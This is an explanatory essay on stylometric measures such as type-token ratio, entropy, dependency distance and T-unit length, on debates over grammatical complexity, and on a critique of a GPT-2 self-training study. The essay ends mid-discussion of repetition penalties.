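# Stylometric measures of machine-generated text, and what aggregate scores hide

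## What stylometric measures count

Stylometry is the measurement of writing style. Stylometrists compare texts by counting features such as distinct words, commas or passive verbs. Scholars first developed the method to work out who wrote anonymous or disputed texts. In 1887 the American physicist Thomas Mendenhall compared writers by the lengths of their words. According to Wang's (2026) survey of the field, *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift*, Mendenhall thought word length was useful only for ruling candidates out. The British statistician Udny Yule followed in 1944 with a measure of how heavily a writer repeats words. In 1964 Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace attributed twelve disputed *Federalist* papers, essays in favour of the US constitution, to James Madison, mainly by how often common words such as "upon" appeared.

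Researchers now apply the same kind of counting to text from large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, compared human, AI-generated and AI-edited documents on fourteen measures, including vocabulary variety, sentence length and the depth of grammatical trees. A rise in one of these measures shows that the vocabulary has become richer overall, or the grammar more complex, only if the measure tracks what its name suggests, which depends on how it is calculated.

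### Counting words

A token is each running word of a text, and a type is each distinct word. Labbé, Labbé and Savoy (2026), in *Is Trump's Vocabulary Poor?*, give the example "I saw a man with a saw", which has seven tokens and five types. The type-token ratio, or TTR, divides the number of types V by the number of tokens N:

TTR = V / N

For this sentence the ratio is 5/7, or 0.71. A higher value means less repetition.

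Even this simple ratio depends on what the analyst counts as a word. Counting dictionary entries gives six distinct items in the same sentence and raises the ratio to 0.86, because the verb "saw" belongs under "see" and the noun does not. (In a longer text, this choice usually lowers the ratio, because "walk", "walks" and "walked" count as one entry.) Shan and colleagues count punctuation marks as tokens, whereas Rosillo-Rodes, San Miguel and Sánchez (2024), in *Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora*, first remove punctuation and numbers. TTRs from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

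TTR also ignores how the repetition is spread across the vocabulary. One measure of this is the share of hapax legomena, V₁ / V, where V₁ is the number of types that occur only once. In six collections of books, web pages and tweets, each of more than a billion words, Rosillo-Rodes and colleagues found that between roughly 40 and 62 per cent of all types occurred just once.

Shannon entropy uses the whole frequency distribution. If p(w) is the share of tokens that belong to the type w, then

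H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w)

with the sum running over all types. The result, in bits, describes how hard it is to guess a word drawn at random from the text. It is highest when every type is equally common and low when a few types dominate. Rosillo-Rodes and colleagues separate it from TTR with a toy language of two words. Three ten-word texts in this language all have a TTR of 2/10. If the two words split the text five to five, the entropy is 1 bit. At two to eight it is about 0.72, and at one to nine about 0.47. (The paper gives the values in natural-logarithm units, so its figures are smaller by a constant factor.)

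Mean word length is the number of letters divided by the number of words, and mean sentence length is the number of words divided by the number of sentences. Neither average shows how much the lengths vary. A writer who alternates five-word and thirty-five-word sentences has the same mean sentence length as one who writes only twenty-word sentences.

Shuffling the words within each sentence changes none of these numbers, so an analyst studying grammar needs a measure that depends on how the words connect.

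### Counting links between words

A dependency tree links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on, such as an article to its noun or a subject to its verb. One word, usually the main verb, depends on nothing and is the root. Software called a parser draws the links, with some errors.

Tree depth is the number of links on the longest path from the root down to a word. Dependency distance is the number of word positions between a word and the word it depends on, and its mean over a sentence is

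mean dependency distance = (1 / |D|) Σ |h − d|

where D is the set of links, and h and d are the positions of the two words that each link joins.

Papers also differ in how they calculate depth and distance. In *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a depth of 3 and a mean distance of 1.5 for the German sentence "Es gibt drei Runden" ("There are three rounds"). They count an extra link from the root to an artificial starting point above it; without that link, the depth is 2 and the mean distance 1.33. Papers also differ in how they score a whole text. Shan and colleagues take the deepest point in a passage. Liu (2026) reports a mean in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It*, a study of models that learn repeatedly from their own output. Unlike a mean, a maximum can never fall when a passage gains sentences.

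### Two sentences of nine words

Two invented sentences show how the measures behave. One strings phrases together with "and":

The cook washed kettles and saucers and the plates.

The other places a relative clause between the subject and its verb:

The cook that the guests praised washed the plates.

Each has nine words and seven types, so both have a TTR of 7/9. Each also has 42 letters, so their mean word length is the same.

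For the trees, suppose the parser attaches each item in a series to the item before it, and each "and" to the item on its left. In the chain sentence, "washed" is the root, "kettles" depends on "washed", "saucers" on "kettles", "plates" on "saucers", and the last "the" on "plates", which makes a path of four links. The longest path in the nested sentence also has four links, from "washed" to "cook", "praised", "guests" and "the".

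Dependency distance does separate the two sentences. In the chain sentence, the distances for the eight dependent words, in order, are 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1 and 3, which sum to 11 and average 1.38. In the nested sentence, they are 1, 5, 3, 1, 1, 4, 1 and 2, which sum to 18 and average 2.25. The largest distance, 5, is between "cook" and "washed", which the relative clause separates.

| Measure | Chain sentence | Nested sentence |
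|---|---|---|
| TTR | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Share of types used once | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Entropy (bits) | 2.73 | 2.64 |
| Mean word length (letters) | 4.67 | 4.67 |
| Tree depth (links) | 4 | 4 |
| Mean dependency distance | 1.38 | 2.25 |
| Relative clauses | 0 | 1 |

In this table, the nested sentence has more words used only once, but its entropy is lower because "the" occurs three times. Both numbers are supposed to describe variety of vocabulary, yet they rank the sentences in opposite orders.

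The tie in word length depends on the measure. Some studies instead report the share of long words. Labbé and colleagues describe a version that counts words of six letters or more, which gives each sentence four long words. Shan and colleagues count only words of more than six letters, which gives the chain sentence two and the nested sentence one.

The tie in depth is also easy to break. Adding "and the bowls" to the chain raises its depth to five, above that of the nested sentence, although the chain still contains no subordinate clause. Under Universal Dependencies, another widely used convention, every later item in a series attaches to the first item, and each "and" attaches to the item on its right. The original chain sentence then has a depth of three and a mean distance of 1.75, and extra items no longer deepen it. So whether a list counts as "deep" depends partly on the annotation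 scheme.

Dependency distance does not reliably detect relative clauses either. If the nested sentence is rearranged as "The cook washed the plates that the guests praised", it keeps the same words and still has one relative clause, but the mean distance falls from 2.25 to 1.75 because the clause no longer separates the subject from the verb. The chain sentence also has a mean of 1.75 under Universal Dependencies. Only the last row of the table, which counts relative clauses directly, reliably shows which sentences contain one.

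### The effect of text length

TTR has a further weakness that nine-word examples of equal length cannot show: it falls as a text gets longer. Zechner (2023), in *Length Dependence of Vocabulary Richness*, gives the reason. The more words a writer has already used, the more likely it is that the next one will be a repeat. Vocabulary keeps growing, but more slowly than the text does. Linguists describe this growth with Heaps' law,

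V = αN^β

where α and β are constants for a given body of text and β lies between 0 and 1. Dividing both sides by N gives

TTR = αN^(−b), with b = 1 − β

Rosillo-Rodes and colleagues measured b between 0.38 and 0.45 in their six collections. At b = 0.4, doubling the length of a text lowers its TTR by about 24 per cent, and a tenfold increase lowers it by about 60 per cent. These exponents come from samples of at least 2.5 million words. TTR falls more slowly at the start of a text, where most words are still new.

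Entropy tends to rise with text length. The entropy of a 100-word text cannot exceed log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, even if no word repeats, while the ceiling for 1,000 words is about 10 bits. Longer texts also include more rare words, which spread the distribution out. In large samples, entropy rises very slowly. Rosillo-Rodes and colleagues derived a formula for this growth from word-frequency statistics, but to fit five of their six collections they had to scale the predicted growth down to between 3 and 6 per cent of its theoretical size.

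Type-token ratio (TTR) and entropy, two measures of lexical diversity, move in opposite directions when only the length of the text changes, so they correlate negatively across samples of different lengths. Rosillo-Rodes and colleagues point out that earlier work found a positive correlation among samples of the same length. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

In the first US presidential debate of 2024, one of those Labbé and colleagues studied, Donald Trump spoke 8,064 words and used 1,184 types, a TTR of 0.147. Joe Biden spoke 6,729 words and used 1,193 types, a TTR of 0.177. Some of that gap would appear even between two equally varied speakers, because Trump spoke for longer. Biden's vocabulary was still more varied, since he used more types in fewer words, but the TTRs don't reliably measure by how much.

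Estimating the size of the difference requires knowing how many types Trump would have used in 6,729 words. Drawing words at random from his transcript overestimates this number, by more than 10 per cent around the middle of the speech, because speakers stay on a subject for a while and reuse its vocabulary, whereas random draws mix all the subjects from the start. Labbé and colleagues allow for this by treating part of the vocabulary as general and part as specific to a topic, with the topical part growing in proportion to the text's length. They estimate that Trump would have used 1,062 types, 11 per cent fewer than Biden.

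A simpler remedy is to hold length fixed throughout. Windowed TTR cuts a text into K stretches of w words, often 50 or 100, and averages the ratio over them:

windowed TTR = (1 / K) Σ V_k / w

where V_k is the number of types in stretch k. The stretches can lie end to end, or the window can slide forward one word at a time, which gives the moving-average version, MATTR. Either way the total length of the text largely drops out.

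Windowed TTR also misses repetition beyond the window. A text that repeated the same 300 different words in the same order would have a perfect windowed TTR at w = 50. The window size can also change how texts rank. Zechner compared Swedish collections at several sizes. With 100-word pieces, all the novels scored below most of the social media; with 10,000-word pieces, two of the four collections of novels scored above all the social media except Twitter. Zechner recommends 10,000 words, or 1,000 if the texts are short. Many chatbot answers are shorter than 1,000 words, so studies of machine text tend to use small windows and measure only local repetition.

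Earlier researchers looked for a formula that would cancel the effect of text length. Pierre Guiraud proposed V / √N, and Gustav Herdan proposed log V / log N. In 1998 Fiona Tweedie and Harald Baayen tested a range of these supposedly constant indices on English literary texts, including *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. They found that only three were constant or nearly so in theory, and that all of them varied substantially and systematically with text length in practice. The same happens in Zechner's Swedish data, where Herdan's index falls steadily as samples grow and Guiraud's rises.

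How bleak the 1998 result is depends on how much drift one tolerates. Wang's survey concludes that the premise of length-independence is false for every index. Tanaka-Ishii and Aihara (2015), in *Computational Constancy Measures of Texts*, read the same study as leaving two candidates that settle down once a text is long enough, and on larger collections they retain only one of the pair, Yule's K:

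K = 10⁴ × (Σ m²V_m − N) / N²

Here V_m is the number of types that occur exactly m times. If ten words are all different, the sum is 10 and K is 0. If one word occurs ten times, the sum is 100 and K is 9,000. K stays stable as a text grows because squaring m gives frequent words most of the weight. Their shares of the text settle early, and the rare words that keep appearing hardly affect the sum. Yule wanted to use K to identify authors, but Tanaka-Ishii and Aihara found that it cannot do so.

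### What to divide by

Longer texts contain more of nearly everything, so analysts divide the count of a single construction by the number of words, sentences or texts.

Editing can make passives more frequent by one measure and less frequent by another. Suppose an editor expands a report from 1,000 to 1,500 words but keeps it at 50 sentences. The number of passive verbs rises from 10 to 12, and the rate per sentence rises from 0.20 to 0.24, but the rate per 1,000 words falls from 10 to 8. The rate per word measures how much of the prose consists of passives, while the rate per sentence measures how many an average sentence contains. The rate per sentence usually rises when sentences grow longer, even if passives make up no more of the prose.

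Studies of machine text mix these denominators, sometimes within one paper. Liu reports the rates of seventeen constructions and marks, including relative clauses, per word, but also reports a measure of embedding that counts subordinate clauses, including relative clauses, per sentence. If sentence length differs between two sets of texts, the two measures can give different results even when both are correct.

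It can also make sense to divide a word's count by the number of opportunities to use it, since a writer can use "big" only where some word for size is needed. Maciej Eder tried this in 2022 on a collection of novels, dividing each word's count by the combined count of that word and words close to it in meaning, instead of by the total number of words in the text. Wang reports that a standard attribution method improved from 0.908 to 0.959, where 1 is perfect, using the same list of words.

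### Summary measures, composite scores and feature rates

Stylometric measures differ in how much information they combine. A feature rate measures how often one construction or punctuation mark appears, such as passives per 1,000 words. A summary measure describes a whole text with one number, such as TTR, mean word length or mean tree depth. Texts with many different sets of feature rates can have the same summary measure. For example, the two nine-word sentences use different constructions but both have a tree depth of four.

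A composite score goes a step further and joins several measures by a formula. Readability formulas, which typically combine sentence length with some measure of word difficulty, are the best-known kind. Wang and colleagues use a smaller one for syntax:

score = ½ × (words / heads) + ½ × depth

A head is a word that at least one other word depends on. The German sentence about the rounds has four words, three heads (counting the artificial starting point) and a depth of 3, so its score is (4/3 + 3)/2, or about 2.17. A sentence with one more word per head and one less level of depth would have the same score. The weights of one half are a choice, and different weights could rank the sentences differently.

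Feature rates avoid this kind of cancellation, but their accuracy depends on how well a program finds the feature. To count passives, Liu searches for a form of "be" followed by a verb in "-ed". The search catches "was washed" and misses "was written". If a model shifted from regular to irregular verbs, the measured rate of passives would fall even though its use of the passive had not changed.

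## Grammatical complexity in human writing: phrases against clauses

Linguists who study human writing disagree about whether one number can measure grammatical complexity. Many researchers, especially those who study second-language learners, rely on sentence length or similar averages. Critics call these omnibus measures because a single score is supposed to cover every kind of construction. The corpus linguist Douglas Biber and his colleagues instead count each construction separately, by its structure and its function in the sentence. They compare the counts across registers, which are varieties of language tied to a situation of use, such as conversation or news. They call this the register-functional approach. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text* (2025) notes that several studies have since applied Biber's features to text from chatbots.

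Both sides define complexity similarly, as extra structure added to a simple phrase or clause, but they disagree about whether different kinds of it should be counted in one total.

### One length, different grammar

The best-known omnibus measure is the mean length of the T-unit, a main clause together with all its dependent clauses. "She left because he stayed" is one T-unit, while "She left and he stayed" is two. The American language educator Kellogg Hunt proposed the measure in 1964 (Thomas, 2023, *The T-unit as a measure of 'syntactic maturity'*). Hunt found that the average length rose from fourth-grade pupils to adults. Drawing on the transformational grammar of the day, he explained that writers were learning to combine simple sentences into complex ones. Teachers and researchers kept using the measure long after it had lost this theoretical justification.

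T-units have an advantage over sentences. A child who joins everything with "and" writes very long sentences, but the T-units stay short. Sentences also depend on punctuation, which makes them useless for speech, as Bulté, Housen and Pallotti (2024) point out in *Complexity and Difficulty in Second Language Acquisition*.

But the length of a T-unit does not reveal what made it long. Biber and Gray (2011), in *Is conversation more grammatically complex than academic writing?*, quote this sentence from a conversation:

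You know you could get what you wanted.

And *Accounting for the entire system of complexity features*, a 2025 paper from the register-functional camp, includes this one among its examples:

McKenna wrote about the origins of human language.

Each sentence is a single T-unit of eight words. The conversational sentence has three clauses, because "what you wanted" is the object of "get" and everything after "know" is the object of "know". The sentence about McKenna has only one clause, and much of its extra material modifies nouns: "human" modifies "language", and "of human language" modifies "origins".

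| Measure | "You know…" | "McKenna wrote…" |
|---|---|---|
| Words per T-unit | 8 | 8 |
| Clauses per T-unit | 3 | 1 |
| Words per clause | 2.7 | 8 |
| Finite clauses serving as objects | 2 | 0 |
| Phrases modifying a noun | 0 | 2 |
| Sum of the last two rows | 2 | 2 |

The tie in T-unit length follows from simple arithmetic:

words per T-unit = words per clause × clauses per T-unit

A writer can use fewer clauses and put more words in each without changing the length of the sentence. Tree depth, which also could not distinguish the two nine-word sentences, rises whether clauses are nested inside clauses or phrases inside phrases. Biber and Gray give examples of nested clauses from a conversation ("we would want to have it sound like it's coming from us") and nested phrases from a psychology article ("the statistical link between schizophrenia and membership in the lower socioeconomic classes").

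These examples are typical of their registers. Biber and Gray compared about 4.2 million words of American conversation with about 3 million words of research articles and found roughly twice as many dependent clauses in the conversation, although relative clauses were more frequent in the articles. The articles relied instead on adjectives and nouns placed before other nouns and, above all, on prepositional phrases after them. If subordinate clauses were the measure of complexity, conversation would therefore count as more grammatically complex than research articles.

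Biber, Gray and Poonpon argue in *Should we use characteristics of conversation to measure grammatical complexity* that T-unit and subordination measures fit conversation much better than academic prose. Language teachers have often taken more subordination as a sign of progress in writing, so if the paper is right, a student could lose points for learning to write like a scientist.

### A test with 25 constructions

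If grammatical complexity is one quantity, texts that are rich in one complex construction should tend to be rich in the others. Biber, Tove Larsson and Gregory Hancock tested this in two 2024 papers, and the 2025 follow-up reanalysed the same data.

They sorted 25 constructions into a grid of nine cells by structure and function. The three structures are finite dependent clauses, whose verbs carry tense; nonfinite dependent clauses, such as "to verify this hypothesis"; and phrases. The three functions are modifying a noun, modifying or completing some other phrase, and serving as part of a clause, such as the object of its verb. The same structure can serve different functions. For example, a clause beginning with "which" may modify a noun, while one beginning with "how" may be the object of "know".

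The corpus contained 1,532 texts and about 7.3 million words from eight registers: conversation, classroom teaching, university lectures, opinion blogs, fiction, newspaper articles, textbooks and research articles. The researchers calculated the rate of each construction per 1,000 words in every text, then correlated these rates across texts. A correlation of +1 means that two rates rise and fall together in exact proportion, and −1 means that one rises in exact proportion as the other falls. They compared four ways of grouping the constructions: all together, by structure, by function, and by both structure and function. They accepted a group only if every pair of constructions in it correlated above +0.2.

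The complexity features did not form a single group. In only two of the nine cells did the features correlate strongly with one another. One cell contains phrases that modify nouns, namely adjectives, nouns before nouns, "of" phrases and other prepositional phrases, with correlations between +0.54 and +0.80. The other contains finite clauses that serve as parts of a larger clause: adverbial clauses such as "if you want", and "that" and "wh-" clauses that complete a verb. Their correlations were lower, at about +0.38 to +0.47.

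Every correlation between the two groups was negative, from −0.65 to −0.35. Texts with many noun-modifying phrases tend to have few of these clauses. *Dimensions of Text Complexity in the Spoken and Written Modes* (2024), one of the two original papers, found the same opposition within speech and within writing, though the patterns were stronger in writing.

A construction's grammatical function mattered more than its structure. Adverbs that modify a whole clause, such as "afterwards" in "I raved about it afterwards", are phrases by structure, but they correlated positively with the finite clauses (+0.44 to +0.60) and negatively with adjectives before nouns (about −0.7). A count of "phrases" that included both these adverbs and adjectives would combine constructions whose frequencies move in opposite directions.

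The opposition does not extend to all of grammar. Ten of the 25 constructions, including finite relative clauses, had no correlation above +0.25 with any other construction. The full opposition also does not appear in every kind of writing. When Biber, Larsson and colleagues repeated the test on university students' work in *Comparing theory-based models of grammatical complexity in student writing*, only the finite clauses formed a correlated group. They may be right to connect this with students' still-developing command of the phrasal style, but student writing also spans a narrower range than a corpus running from chat to research articles, which by itself tends to weaken correlations.

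### Why a total can stay flat

When two groups of grammatical features are negatively correlated, their sum is a poor guide to either. Suppose a text has 130 noun-modifying phrases and 40 finite clauses per 1,000 words, and a revised version has 150 and 20. The total is 170 in both versions, even though clauses have halved and phrases have risen by 15 per cent. Scientific prose has shifted the same way since the eighteenth century, from dependent clauses towards nouns with many modifiers.

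The same effect can be written as a formula. Let P and C be the rates of phrases and clauses, rescaled so that each has a variance of 1 across texts, and let r be the correlation between them. Then

variance of (P + C) = 2 + 2r

If the groups were uncorrelated, the total would have a variance of 2. At r = −0.5, the variance is 1, the same as for either group alone. That correlation is roughly the middle of the range that Biber and colleagues measured for pairs of constructions. At r = −1, the total would not vary at all.

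Another problem with adding up raw rates is that common constructions outweigh rare ones. In the research articles, nouns modify other nouns 54.9 times per 1,000 words, while clauses like the one in "a phrase used in the recruitment industry" occur only 1.1 times. That is nearly three times the corpus average of 0.4, but the increase adds less than one construction per 1,000 words to a total.

Subtracting clauses from phrases gives a single number that would have revealed the invented revision, since it rises from 90 to 130. The follow-up paper treats the two groups as opposite ends of one scale, so a difference fits its approach better than a sum does. But the difference alone doesn't show how each count changed. It would also have risen from 90 to 130 if the writer had added 40 phrases and kept every clause.

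### Texts and register averages

The ten constructions without a clear partner became easier to group when the follow-up paper changed the unit of analysis. It averaged each construction's rate within each of eight registers, then correlated the constructions using those averages. The noun-modifying phrases now correlated with one another above +0.85 and the finite clauses above +0.65, while correlations between the two groups ran from −0.64 to −0.91. Nearly all the remaining constructions joined one group or the other. The "literate" group had fourteen constructions, most frequent in informational writing, and the "oral" group had eleven, most frequent in conversation. Finite relative clauses joined the literate group only weakly; they are common in newspapers and lectures but rather rare in research articles.

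Two constructions can correlate weakly across individual texts but strongly across register averages. This can happen when the rate of a construction in a text depends partly on the register and partly on the individual text. If register accounts for a tenth of the variation in each construction, and only that part is shared, the two correlate at 0.1 across texts. Averaging dozens or hundreds of texts in each register removes most of the individual variation, so the correlation between the averages comes close to 1.

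Rare constructions add to the noise. The conversation files average only about 440 words, so a construction that occurs once per 1,000 words will be missing from most of them, whatever the speakers' habits.

The paper cautions that correlations between averages are likely to be larger because averaging discards the variation within each register. Eight averages are also very few. The paper gives 0.549 as the threshold for statistical significance with eight registers, but that is the value for ten, and the value for eight is about 0.62. The correlations within and between the two core groups exceed 0.62, though some only narrowly. But 25 constructions make 300 pairs, so some of the other correlations would exceed the threshold by chance.

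A check of the individual texts considered only whether each correlation was positive or negative. Almost all the signs matched the register-level grouping. This is encouraging but not independent evidence, because the texts were pooled from all eight registers, and differences between registers also affect correlations across the pooled texts. Correlations within one register at a time would be a cleaner test. For now, the opposition between the two core groups is well supported at both the register and text levels, while the division of all 25 constructions into two groups mainly describes registers. It does not justify predicting that a particular writer who uses more of one literate construction will use more of the others.

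### The case for omnibus measures

Biber, Gray and colleagues (2020), who criticise omnibus measures, accept in *Investigating grammatical complexity in L2 English writing research* that they can predict student performance effectively. They object only to treating the measures as a description of the grammar. *Large and Fine-Grained Complexity Measures and Writing Quality among Iranian EFL Learners* reports that a model whose measures included T-unit length and dependent clauses per T-unit explained 35.6 per cent of the variance in raters' scores for 146 argumentative essays. That is useful for a marker, but it leaves nearly two thirds of the variance unexplained. Even when a measure predicts marks, it may not identify what the better writers did differently.

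A stronger defence came in a 2025 exchange in *Language Learning*. Bulté and colleagues had recommended a small set of core measures that every study could report, so that results would accumulate across the field. Biber's side replied in *Grammatical Analysis Is Required to Describe Grammatical (and "Syntactic") Complexity* (2025). According to Cooper's summary in *The Construction Complexity Calculator (ConPlex)* (2025), the reply compared using such measures to describing the complexity of a forest by the average height of its trees and the average number of branches.

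Bulté, Housen and Pallotti (2025), in *On Umbrellas and Omnibuses*, answered that coarse and fine measures serve different purposes but are equally valid. They also questioned whether how often a construction occurs measures complexity at all. For example, "John left after Pete arrived" and "John left after Pete's arrival" differ in grammar, but they saw no structural reason to call one more complex than the other.

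This objection has force, because a list of 25 rates describes a text without ranking it, and comparing the overall complexity of two texts still requires a rule for combining the rates. The objection matters less to a researcher who wants to know whether the grammar has changed, because a total can miss the replacement of a clause, such as "after Pete arrived", with a phrase, such as "after Pete's arrival".

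Cooper, who takes neither side, calls the forest comparison valid but still sees a place for omnibus measures, because they can cover many registers and languages without a separate list of constructions for each. The tool in Cooper's paper calculates one such score, which Nelson proposed in 2024, from the variety of word-class sequences in a sentence and the variety of words that fill them. The scores generally rose with proficiency in learners' English, Czech, German and Italian. Comparing 25 hand-defined constructions across those languages would take far more work.

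Detailed counts also depend on being able to identify the units. Mylläri (2020), in *Words, clauses, sentences, and T-units in learner language*, examined 352 texts by learners of Finnish and found that they were often hard to divide into clauses or T-units. This difficulty affects counts of adverbial clauses as much as T-unit measures.

The two sides disagree less about T-unit length than their exchange suggests. Bulté and colleagues leave it out of their core measures and acknowledge that a long T-unit may consist of a few long clauses or many short ones. They recommend measuring words per phrase, phrases per clause and clauses per T-unit separately. In their reply, they point out that two of these ratios easily distinguish a pair of sentences that Biber's side had used to discredit T-unit length, while most individual construction rates would be zero for both sentences. The same is true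 of the pair in the table above, where one sentence has 3 clauses per T-unit and the other has 1, and about 20 of the 25 rates would be zero for both.

The ratios are an improvement and are easy to calculate, but they do not distinguish constructions by grammatical function. If "phrases per clause" counts adverbs along with the phrases that modify nouns, it adds together constructions that correlate at around −0.7 in Biber's data, so they again cancel each other out, this time within the phrase count. Bulté and colleagues suggest developing more targeted measures, beginning with separate ones for the nominal and clausal levels.

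## Training a model on its own text: summary measures rise while constructions decline

In human writing, a total can stay flat while phrases replace clauses. The mismatch is sharper in Liu's self-training study, in which a small language model learned repeatedly from its own output. Average tree depth, word length and vocabulary rose, while questions, passives and relative clauses became rarer.

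Self-training means repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own output, where fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of texts. Researchers study this loop because developers train new models on web pages, which increasingly contain machine-generated text. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes how self-training can lead to "model collapse", in which rare events disappear from the output first, and later the output narrows until it has little in common with the original data. Liu agrees that the model loses something, but disputes that it loses everything at the same rate.

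### How Liu ran the experiment

Liu's main experiment used the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards. In each generation, from 0 to 10, the model wrote 3,000 texts from a set of 32 prompts. Each text was 256 tokens (word pieces) long, or roughly 190 English words. Between generations, Liu fine-tuned the model for a single pass on the texts it had just written, without adding any human writing.

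A language model writes by giving every possible next token a score. The software converts the scores to probabilities and draws a token at random. Liu adjusted this draw in four ways:

- A temperature of 0.9 made the likely tokens slightly likelier.
- Top-k sampling kept only the 50 likeliest tokens.
- Nucleus sampling kept only the likeliest tokens that together made up 95 per cent of the probability.
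- A repetition penalty of 1.1 lowered the chances of any token that the text already contained.

Liu then took 2,000 random texts from each generation and counted seventeen constructions and marks, partly with the spaCy parser and partly with simple searches. Liu also calculated six summary measures.

A control run put the same model through the same number of generations, but fine-tuned it on 3,000 fresh human texts each time. Liu describes the resulting changes in the seventeen rates as near zero, which is fair compared with the near-disappearance of question marks in the main run. But the steepest slope in the control was 0.046 per generation on a logarithmic scale. Over ten generations, a slope of that size produces a fall of 37 per cent or a rise of 58 per cent, depending on its direction. The control therefore rules out ordinary fine-tuning as the cause of the largest declines, but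 it is weaker evidence about the smaller ones.

### Two readings of the same texts

Five of the six summary measures rose.

| Summary measure | Generation 0 | Generation 10 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree depth | 3.82 | 5.55 | +45.5% |
| Clause embedding | 1.86 | 2.48 | +33.4% |
| Mean word length (letters) | 4.91 | 6.15 | +25.3% |
| TTR over 100 words (%) | 89.2 | 98.0 | +9.8% |
| Share of words used once | – | – | +4.9% |
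| Dependency distance | – | – | −4.3% |

By these measures, the model's grammar became more elaborate and its vocabulary more varied. But eleven of the seventeen feature rates fell, several by more than half.

| Feature (rate per token) | Change by generation 4 | Change by generation 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Discourse markers ("however") | +115% | +126% |
| Regular past tense ("-ed") | +53% | +80% |
| Hedges ("some argue") | +59% | +44% |
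| Em-dashes | +30% | +29% |
| Sentences opening with "and", "but" or "so" | −2% | +19% |
| Adverbial clauses | +8% | +2% |
| Coordination within a sentence | −18% | −14% |
| Quotation marks | −11% | −15% |
| Relative clauses | −34% | −28% |
| Irregular past tense | −46% | −52% |
| Subjunctives | −66% | −53% |
| Passives | −67% | −56% |
| Parentheses | −64% | −57% |
| Semicolons | −72% | −64% |
| Colons | −63% | −65% |
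| Question marks | −95% | −92% |
| Exclamation marks | −97% | −99% |

Passives, parentheses, relative clauses and subjunctives had all fallen to or near their lowest levels by generation 4, and then recovered slightly. Liu writes that once a model underproduces a deep construction, the deficit compounds from one generation to the next, but the GPT-2 figures look more like a steep drop to a new level.

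Liu calls the combination of rising averages and falling constructions the Superficial Complexity Paradox. The proposed explanation is that the later sentences grow by chaining, in which the model strings together connectives, conjunctions and lists, whereas earlier sentences nested one clause inside another. Tree depth rises either way. (Liu also argues that constructions decline faster the more layers of grammar they need, which is a separate claim.)

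The nine-word sentence about kettles, saucers and plates showed that a longer list deepens a tree if the parser attaches each item to the one before it. spaCy chains list items this way, so longer lists could have deepened Liu's trees. The small drop in dependency distance is consistent with this explanation, since the links in a chain are short. It is unclear whether this happened in GPT-2's text, and several features of the experiment complicate the comparison between the two tables.

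### Clauses per sentence, constructions per token

Liu counts clause embedding per sentence but the seventeen features per token, and reports that the sentences grew longer.

Suppose that relative clauses fall from 10 to 7.2 per 1,000 words, which is Liu's 28 per cent, while the average sentence grows from 20 words to 30. (These rates and lengths are invented.) The number of relative clauses per sentence is then

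- before: 10 × 20 / 1,000 = 0.20
- after: 7.2 × 30 / 1,000 = 0.22

So relative clauses became rarer per word but slightly more common per sentence. The rate per sentence rises only if sentences lengthen by more than 39 per cent. Clause embedding rose by 33 per cent per sentence, from 1.86 clauses to 2.48. If sentences lengthened from 20 to 30 words, that is a fall of 11 per cent per word, from 93 clauses per 1,000 words to 83.

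The two tables may conflict on relative clauses only because they use different denominators. The other declines are too large to explain this way. Sentences would have to more than double in length to keep the number of passives per sentence constant, and become about twelve times as long to do the same for questions.

### The clauses missing from the panel

The embedding measure also counts complement clauses, which complete a verb or adjective, as in "some argue that prices will fall". Liu's seventeen main features don't include a rate for these clauses. They appear only in an extra set of five features, for which Liu gives correlations across the set as a whole. If complement clauses increased, embedding could rise even while relative clauses fell.

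Relative clauses probably make up a small part of the embedding score. In a separate GPT-2 sample, generated with somewhat different decoding settings, Liu found about 12 relative clauses per 1,000 tokens. In sentences of 20 to 30 words, that is between 0.24 and 0.36 per sentence, against a total score of 1.86. A 28 per cent fall in relative clauses would therefore lower the score by at most 0.1, and a modest rise in other clauses would offset that.

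Liu's own example from generation 10 supports the same conclusion. Liu wrongly describes this 40-word sentence about climate change as one long chain with no embedded question and no subordination except a single "while" clause. Everything after "some argue" is a complement clause, "how quickly humans can adapt" is an embedded question, and "so it can become more dangerous" is another subordinate clause. The sentence also includes "addressing the problems", a clause without a tensed verb, and "posed by climate change", a shortened passive.

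The sentence contains no "and", "or" or list, so chaining adds nothing to its depth. If the parser analyzes it correctly, the longest path has ten links and runs from "argue" through the "while" clause to "addressing", "posed" and finally "climate". Nearly half of those links lead into a clause nested inside another clause.

The generation 0 example has a complement clause and two relative clauses, which begin with "who" and "whose". The later sample has no relative clauses and uses other subordinate clauses instead. Two hand-picked sentences can't establish a trend, but these illustrate a change in the kinds of subordination better than a loss of it.

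The panel also offers little support for the chaining account. Discourse markers and opening conjunctions usually attach straight to the main verb, so a sentence that begins with "However" gains a branch one link long, which makes the tree wider but not deeper. Coordination within sentences could make it deeper, but its rate per token fell by 14 per cent, so it could have increased per sentence only if sentences grew by at least 17 per cent. Another possible source of depth is the string of prepositional phrases found in academic prose, such as "steps towards a solution to the problem of", which adds depth with short links. Neither Liu's panel nor the six summary measures count these strings separately.

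### What the repetition penalty does

The decoding settings are a more mundane possible explanation for the rise in TTR. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) introduced the repetition penalty because models that always choose the most likely next token tend to repeat phrases or whole sentences. The penalty lowers the score of every token already generated. They recommended a value of about 1.2 for a model that otherwise picks the top-scoring token.

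Their formula divides the score by the penalty θ. This works for positive scores, but it would make a token with a negative score more likely. A version in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which gives 1.1 to 1.3 as typical values of θ, therefore treats the two cases differently:

new score = score / θ, if the score is positive

new score = score × θ, if the score is negative

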